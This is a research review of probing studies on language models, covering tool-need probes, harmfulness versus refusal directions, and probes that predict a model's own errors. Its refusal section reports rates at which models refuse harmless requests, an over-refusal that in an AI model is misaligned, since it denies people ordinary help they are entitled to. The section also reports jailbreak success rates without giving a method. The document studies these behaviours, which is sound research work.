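A more serious alternative explanation is that the probe tracks task difficulty. Qwen3-14B solved about 78% of easy tasks, 58% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones without tools. From these rates, a predictor that used only the difficulty level would have an AUC of roughly 0.78, compared with 0.957 for the probe. Within each level, the probe's AUC was above 0.9. However, each level combines 15 kinds of task, and a probe could learn which kinds the model usually fails. On six other sets of questions, a probe trained on the benchmark reached an AUC of only 0.68 to 0.80 without retraining, so part of what it had learned was specific to the benchmark.

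Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained a difficulty probe, only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. They used each probe's prediction to choose whether the model's reply would open by saying that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. At one setting, the need probe gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 tool calls per task, and the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with 0.469. The difference is small, and the need probe had more training data. They acknowledge that these results don't establish that the need probe is independent of surface difficulty.

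The method is useful whatever the probe reads. Averaged over the six models, it reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. But a probe can predict failure well even if the model doesn't represent that it will fail, just as a teacher can predict which questions a pupil will get wrong without the pupil knowing.

### Harmful requests and refusals

Recognition is easier to separate from action in refusals, because researchers can judge whether a request is harmful without measuring the model's abilities. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe trained on ordinary examples could be reading either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested which one it reads by using harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused.

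In one study, researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then took harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered, and checked which average the activations for each kind were closer to. Mallen and colleagues' experiments with Alice and Bob had the same structure.

The answer depended on the token position. At the last token of the user's request, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered grouped with other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, the exceptions grouped by what the model did, so the same request grouped with the harmless requests that the model answered. A probe can therefore be truth-following at one position and output-following a few tokens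 later.

Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to this reading of the later position. The model might still represent harmfulness there but refuse harmless requests because it has misclassified them as harmful, which would produce the same grouping. To separate these explanations, they built a direction from each position and steered the models with it. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

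Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. With a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

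The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but the conclusion about judgement is less certain because "No" is also a word of refusal. The refusal direction may have favoured that answer whatever the model's judgement was. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produces "No", although the correct answer is "Certainly". The researchers agreed, in reply to a reader's comment, that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words rather than a considered decision to decline. Asking whether the request is safe would separate these explanations, because "No" would then mean that the request is harmful.

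Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal to classify prompts that a model had failed to refuse. On persuasively worded prompts given to Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. A monitor that read only the refusal signal would tend to miss such prompts, because that signal is weak when the model is about to comply.

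### How the directions diverge across layers

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the two directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It peaked around layer 12 and fell between layers 20 and 28, and by layer 27 the directions were nearly perpendicular.

These measurements alone don't separate harmfulness from refusal. Chua and colleagues calculated both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, with the same labels, and changed only the token position. The divergence could therefore reflect any difference in how the model represents the end of a request and the end of a prompt. The evidence for the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" comes from the exceptions that Zhao and colleagues tested.

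A second comparison is more informative. The researchers calculated two directions from the model's replies, one by comparing harmful replies with benign ones and the other by comparing refusals with harmful replies. At layer 27, each reply direction was aligned with the prompt direction of the same name and nearly orthogonal to the other. A difference in position alone would not produce that pattern.

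Chua and colleagues also examined three groups of prompts that the model had answered with harmful replies instead of refusing. If the refusal direction tracked the model's action, all three groups should have scored low on it. Two did, but the third scored high on refusal and low on harmfulness. At this layer, the refusal direction therefore doesn't reliably predict what the model will do, even though it separated refused from answered requests in Zhao and colleagues' simpler cases.

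In two of the groups, the harmfulness signal was strong once the model had begun its reply. Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. But the reply already contains that content by then, so a probe may be detecting the text rather than the model's recognition of it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model so that harmful requests activated both directions together. The success rate of attempts to get past refusals, averaged over four kinds of attempt, fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. The share of harmless requests the model refused on one test also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered the success rate to 15.7% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 23.9%. Linking the two directions therefore seems to help, which would be surprising if they already carried the same signal.

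### What nearly orthogonal directions show

Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison for tool calls. In the two Qwen models on arithmetic, the need and action directions were fairly similar at some middle layers but nearly orthogonal in late layers at the last token, just before the model responds. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine similarity between the two directions at the last token and last layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues argue that this separation explains why the models don't act on what they recognise.

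Orthogonal directions can nevertheless carry the same information. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector are always equal. One probe puts all its weight on the first and another puts all its weight on the second. Their directions are exactly orthogonal, but their scores are identical on every input. In general, the covariance between two probes' scores is:

cov(w₁ · x, w₂ · x) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights, x is the activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine between the weights leaves out Σ, and the numbers in a model's activations are usually correlated, so a researcher who wants to know whether two probes read the same thing should compare their scores on held-out questions.

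Noise also lowers the cosine. If two probes estimate the same direction with independent errors, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction, their cosine with each other will be about 0.09. This is a concern for TruthfulQA, where Cheng and colleagues had about 570 training questions, while each vector in their 8-billion-parameter models has 4,096 numbers. Noise is a weaker explanation for arithmetic, because the same number of training questions produced more similar directions at earlier layers. Training two need probes on separate halves of the data would show how high the cosine can get when the target is the same.

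A low cosine may also reflect a weak but real relationship between two directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of around 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, which is low but higher than unrelated directions would typically produce.

Even when two directions carry different information, comparing them may add little to what we can learn from the model's behaviour. In Cheng and colleagues' data, whether a tool is needed and whether the model calls one are almost uncorrelated, so accurate probes for the two must give largely unrelated scores. Different directions are therefore an expected result of the mismatch and don't explain it. The last layer is also a poor place to look for a missing connection, because the model could have used its estimate of need in earlier layers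 to decide on the call. By the last layer, only that decision has to affect the next token.

Orthogonal directions can control the same behavior. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found sets of mutually orthogonal directions that all control whether a model refuses. It also showed that changing the activations along one direction can affect another orthogonal to it, because later layers combine them.

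Steering along both directions is more convincing than measuring the cosine between them. In Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment, the two directions had opposite effects on the same question. Cheng and colleagues steered only along the action direction because, they argued, no output faithfully reveals what the model recognises. But they could have steered along the need direction and counted the tool calls. If the number of calls changed with the steering, the model would be using that signal. If it didn't, there would be more support for the claim that the model fails to act on what it recognises.

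## Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

A correctness probe predicts whether the model's answer will match the correct one, without identifying either. Sun and colleagues' detectors for additions mostly did this by comparing two answer probes, but other studies usually train a single probe on the labels "right" and "wrong". A system could use such a probe to pass a question to a stronger model or a person before the first model makes a mistake. But the probe could also do well just by judging how hard a question is, which any capable reader could do without the activations. Testing it on hard questions that the model gets right and easy ones that it gets wrong can help show whether it is only judging difficulty.

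### Probes trained on trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations before it starts answering predict whether its answer will be correct. They gave open-ended questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the activations at each question's last token. They then checked the answer each model gave without random sampling. Like Cox and colleagues, they used a difference-of-means probe, which they trained to separate the questions a model answered correctly from those it got wrong.

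The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other sets. These covered the countries of cities, the birth years of notable people, the winners of Olympic events, simple sums such as 5 plus 2, and GSM8K word problems. For comparison, they trained a classifier on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model produces to summarise each question. The table gives AUCs for two of the six models.

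| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, text / activations | Llama 3.3 70B, text / activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.852 / 0.804 | 0.759 / 0.826 |
| Birth years | 0.630 / 0.722 | 0.583 / 0.708 |
| Cities | 0.663 / 0.732 | 0.672 / 0.880 |
| Olympic medals | 0.623 / 0.680 | 0.568 / 0.770 |
| Simple sums | 0.528 / 0.858 | 0.449 / 0.835 |
| GSM8K | 0.558 / 0.534 | 0.573 / 0.499 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, but the probe usually did better on new subjects. The probe also needed little data, since 2,560 trivia questions gave about the same results as 48,540. Outside GSM8K, asking a model to state its confidence worked better than the probe only for Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums.

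Neither method predicted success on GSM8K well, and the trivia probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions, but the trivia probes reached 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums, which doesn't fit that explanation. The length of the solution may matter more, since a model can make a mistake partway through its working that could not have been predicted at the end of the question. Even so, probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations contain some information about whether the model will succeed.

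The probe beat the text classifier on new subjects, which shows that it uses more than the wording and topic of trivia questions, but it could still be detecting how hard a question is in general. For Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which would be easy for almost any language model.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions. The researchers counted these replies as wrong answers, and the probe gave those questions especially low scores. The probe may therefore partly predict that the model will decline to answer. Leaving those replies out of the test would show how well the probe predicts actual mistakes.

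### Well-known subjects

How often people read about a subject strongly predicts errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They divided the wrong answers by whether the model had relied on what it associates with the subject. To measure this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and recorded how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. An example is answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, because the model has often seen the two names together.

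The best probe separated right answers from associated hallucinations with an AUC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. The subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a measure of fame that requires no access to the model, scored 0.48 and 0.87 respectively. Fame alone therefore predicted the other errors nearly as well as the probe did, and the probe did much worse on associated hallucinations, where fame was no help.

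Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. This result follows partly from how they grouped the errors, because they selected associated hallucinations for resembling right answers in one respect. But these hallucinations also resembled right answers on other measurements, such as the size of the activation vectors at the subject's name. Associated hallucinations were 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects.

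### What the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a much smaller model could predict Llama-3-8B's errors from the question. They used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which can recognise a question's topic and form but contains very little knowledge about the world. A classifier trained on its embeddings predicted the errors with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six data sets.

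A question's topic partly predicts whether a model will get it wrong, since a model that is better at science than history will make more mistakes on history questions. The question's form also helps predict errors, because a model can get a yes/no question right by guessing. Incomplete answer keys make some errors predictable too. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors, and a probe can learn which topics have such gaps.

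On one question set, ParaRel, the encoder scored 0.826 and a neural network trained on Llama's activations scored 0.888. When the training and test questions covered different topics, the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703. Seo and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. By that measure, most of the original score above chance came from the question. The activations had a larger lead when topic was less useful, but the lead may not be specific to Llama. A larger text-only model could recognise an obscure person or place that the small encoder could not, and predict an error for that reason.

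Prompt length is another cue to difficulty. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and predicted whether the model's first program for each task would pass the tests. Prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. Di Cicco then used linear regression to remove the part of each of the 2,560 activations that prompt length predicted, and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe had an AUC of 0.842, so the original probe was not relying on prompt length alone.

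Length is a weak baseline for code, however. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also used word counts to predict success on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, word counts reached 0.86, close to the probe's 0.91. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they reached 0.83, slightly above the probe's 0.81. Di Cicco's probe might beat word counts by more, but that study doesn't report the comparison.

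Limits on output length can also turn a correctness probe into a predictor of long answers. Di Cicco stopped each program at 1,024 tokens, so a task that needed a longer program would count as a failure. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of the model's answers to 600 GSM8K problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct.

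Testing a probe on questions of similar difficulty gives a better idea of what it detects beyond difficulty. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that knew only a problem's group would have an AUC of about 0.77. A probe on the activations after four tokens of reasoning had an AUC of 0.84 overall, 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. The probe therefore adds information beyond the easy/hard label, but it may still be detecting difficulty, which varies within each group. The 512-token limit may also have contributed to its scores, because 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached it.

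Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how well linear probes predict which problems are hard for people and which are hard for a model. They used about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition, with difficulty ratings based on student results. Probes on activations from before the answer predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with success fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model reasoned for longer, while the correlation with student difficulty hardly changed.

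GPT-OSS-20B's success rates are estimated from only five attempts per problem, so they are noisier than the student ratings, and the gap may exaggerate how much harder they are to read from the activations. Still, human difficulty is clearly easy to find in the activations, and a correctness probe could use it. The probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the student ratings did, so they must also use something else. That could be the model's own chance of success, or features that make a problem hard for language models in general but not for students.

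Researchers studying other kinds of failure can use a correctness probe to control for difficulty. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) describes an experiment that changed irrelevant details in physics problems, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and measured whether Qwen2.5-7B became less confident in the right answer. A probe predicted which problems would show this drop in confidence with an AUC of 0.760. The AUC was still 0.738 after removing what a correctness probe could explain, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty.

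### Predictions from another model

If a model's activations contain information about its chance of success that other models lack, the model should predict its own errors better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage when they fine-tuned whole language models to make the predictions. Given only a question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama3-70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama3-70B, reached 78.2%.

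These accuracies are weak evidence. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate, and equal scores may mean only that neither model learned much. When the researchers supplied the answers too, Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether both models' answers were correct. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a model that knows the correct answer can recognise a wrong one without information about the model that gave it.

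Ashuach and colleagues made the comparison with probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). To predict Qwen's errors, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's activations and others on Llama's and Gemma's activations for the same questions. They gave all the probes the same labels, which marked whether Qwen was right. They took the activations from the question's last token and averaged the AUC over layers.

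On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting its errors. Gemma's own activations had a slight advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside predictor for the other models. Gemma may simply represent questions in a way that makes their difficulty easier to detect.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that when models succeed and fail on the same questions, the overlap can hide private information. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If Llama's activations show that Llama is likely to fail, they also predict Qwen's failure fairly well, even if they contain nothing specific to Qwen.

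### Questions that only one model gets right

The researchers therefore scored the probes on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. To avoid the inverted signal described earlier, they did not retrain the probes on this subset. On these questions, the models' own activations had a small but statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual data set, but no advantage in mathematics.

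The advantage on factual questions was about 5%, but this is not five points of AUC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

gap closed = (AUC with own activations − best AUC with another model's) / (1 − best AUC with another model's)

In a later analysis, the researchers added Qwen-3-32B both as a model to predict and as an outside predictor. The table shows the resulting AUC advantage on questions where models differed, averaged over layers and at the best layer.

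| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 / 0.056 | 0.034 / 0.081 | 0.025 / 0.035 | −0.010 / 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 / 0.065 | 0.018 / 0.030 | 0.020 / 0.042 | −0.011 / −0.007 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 / 0.033 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.015 / 0.031 | −0.004 / 0.011 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.000 / 0.005 | 0.022 / 0.012 | 0.015 / 0.045 | −0.009 / 0.001 |

Even with the model's own activations, the probes were poor predictors on questions where models differed. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported differences and percentages imply an average AUC of about 0.75 on all questions but only 0.53 on these. The corresponding figures for the best outside predictor are 0.73 and 0.50.

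Ashuach and colleagues attribute the drop to greater uncertainty, since models tend to differ on questions at the edge of what they know. But selecting questions on which the models differ also removes most of the benefit of detecting difficulty. Suppose a probe's score depends only on how hard a question is for models in general. In this subset, Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, so the score's AUCs for predicting the two models' success add up to 1 and can't both be above 0.5. A correctness probe that relied mainly on shared difficulty would therefore have a high AUC on ordinary questions and an AUC close to chance here, which is roughly what the researchers found.

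The subset might also differ from the training questions in ways that favour a model's own activations. If a probe on Gemma's activations has learned to predict Llama's success from signs of Gemma's own, those signs will support the wrong prediction on every question that only one of the two models gets right. The earlier reply, that greater difficulty can't explain why the outside probes lost more, doesn't account for this disadvantage.

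The probe on the model's own activations can therefore lead on this subset even if it predicts nothing, because the outside probe can score below chance. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the figures imply an average AUC of about 0.50 with its own activations and 0.48 with another model's. The result is still evidence of private information, because the outside probe could score below chance in this way only if the other model's activations contained information about whether that model would answer correctly. But it is weak evidence that a monitor would benefit from this information, since the model's own activations had no reliable advantage on the full sets.

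The advantage was near zero in early layers, became consistently positive around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. Much of the rest of the signal came from familiar names and topics. When the researchers gave the models only the names and nouns from each question, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets and about 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K, where success depends on the structure of the calculation.

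Ashuach and colleagues suggest that other models' activations predict mathematical difficulty just as well because it depends on the problem rather than on a model's memory. The result could also be explained by when the activations were read. Factual answers were limited to 32 tokens, while mathematical solutions could run to 2,048. Much of what determined whether a solution succeeded may therefore have happened after the researchers read the activations.

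### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant, but the activations for the two answers differ only after the model has begun to write. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown, and the researcher sampled four answers to each question.

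An earlier test in the study used activations from just before the line where the model gives its final answer. In one set of 1,557 answers, 56% already contained the correct conclusion in the reasoning before that line, so the probe may have been checking a stated answer rather than predicting one. The later test used only the first 48 tokens and left out answers that already contained a conclusion by then.

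The probe had an AUC of 0.683 when comparing answers to different questions in a new set of 1,164. A baseline using the model's token probabilities and features such as the number of facts and the length of the proof scored 0.681. Combining the probe with the baseline raised the AUC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Question difficulty could therefore explain much of the probe's success.

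In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this result because it is the same for both answers in a pair. But a classifier given only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 75%, so the probe may have learned only what can be learned from the text.

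Both may have been detecting when the model was about to answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the full data, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. This suggests that the first 48 tokens contain signs that the model will answer early, and that answering early often led to mistakes on this task.

The result may also be specific to this model and task. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on another version of the model it ranked 57% of 102. Both intervals include 50%, so these tests neither confirm the effect nor rule it out.

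### Mistakes a model repeats

A probe might detect that a model is unsure, which would help only when the model is unsure about the questions it gets wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by separating errors the model repeats from those it doesn't. They sampled 15 further answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Their probes read the activations after the model had finished answering, so they detected errors rather than predicting them.

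For each kind of error, the researchers trained and tested probes with equal numbers of errors and the same number of right answers. The table gives AUCs for two models on trivia and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the sampled answers varies.

| Model and questions | Probe, repeated / varied errors | Semantic entropy, repeated / varied errors |
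|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 0.792 / 0.925 | 0.461 / 0.882 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 0.792 / 0.927 | 0.522 / 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 0.825 / 0.889 | 0.478 / 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 0.863 / 0.947 | 0.445 / 0.912 |

Semantic entropy can't detect errors that never vary, so its scores near 0.5 are expected. The probes did better, but their scores still dropped by between 0.06 and 0.14. When the researchers trained the probes on one subject and tested them on the other, their AUCs on repeated errors fell to between 0.73 and 0.77 for these two models. This resembles Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes do worse when a wrong answer comes from a strong association.

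The number of varied errors fell in larger models, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A correctness probe could therefore become less useful as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes would be the kind it detects poorly.

A second model can help because its repeated errors are often different. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues gave each question and answer to a second model, trained a probe on its activations and combined the two probes' scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the AUC on repeated errors from 0.792 to 0.866.

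The second model's activations may encode the correct answer, which its probe then reads. That would explain why a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's activations alone detected Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on science questions better than a probe on Qwen's own activations did (AUC 0.874 versus 0.825). Even a 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.813 from only the text of the question and answer, so Qwen's activations added little to what a smaller model could provide.

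Some consistent errors are nevertheless easy to detect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and each of the others contained one small change that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was wrong on the 600 invalid ones. A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument it had not been trained on.

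Because the model gave every question the same answer, predicting whether it was right amounted to predicting whether the conclusion was valid. The probe could find every error by reading the correct answer, without any information about the model's answer or confidence. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the result, since each set of premises appeared with both a valid and an invalid conclusion.

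Much of this information was also in the model's output. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, although "yes" always had the higher score. Changing the score difference required for a "yes" answer raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the score difference had an AUC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added almost nothing to the output scores.
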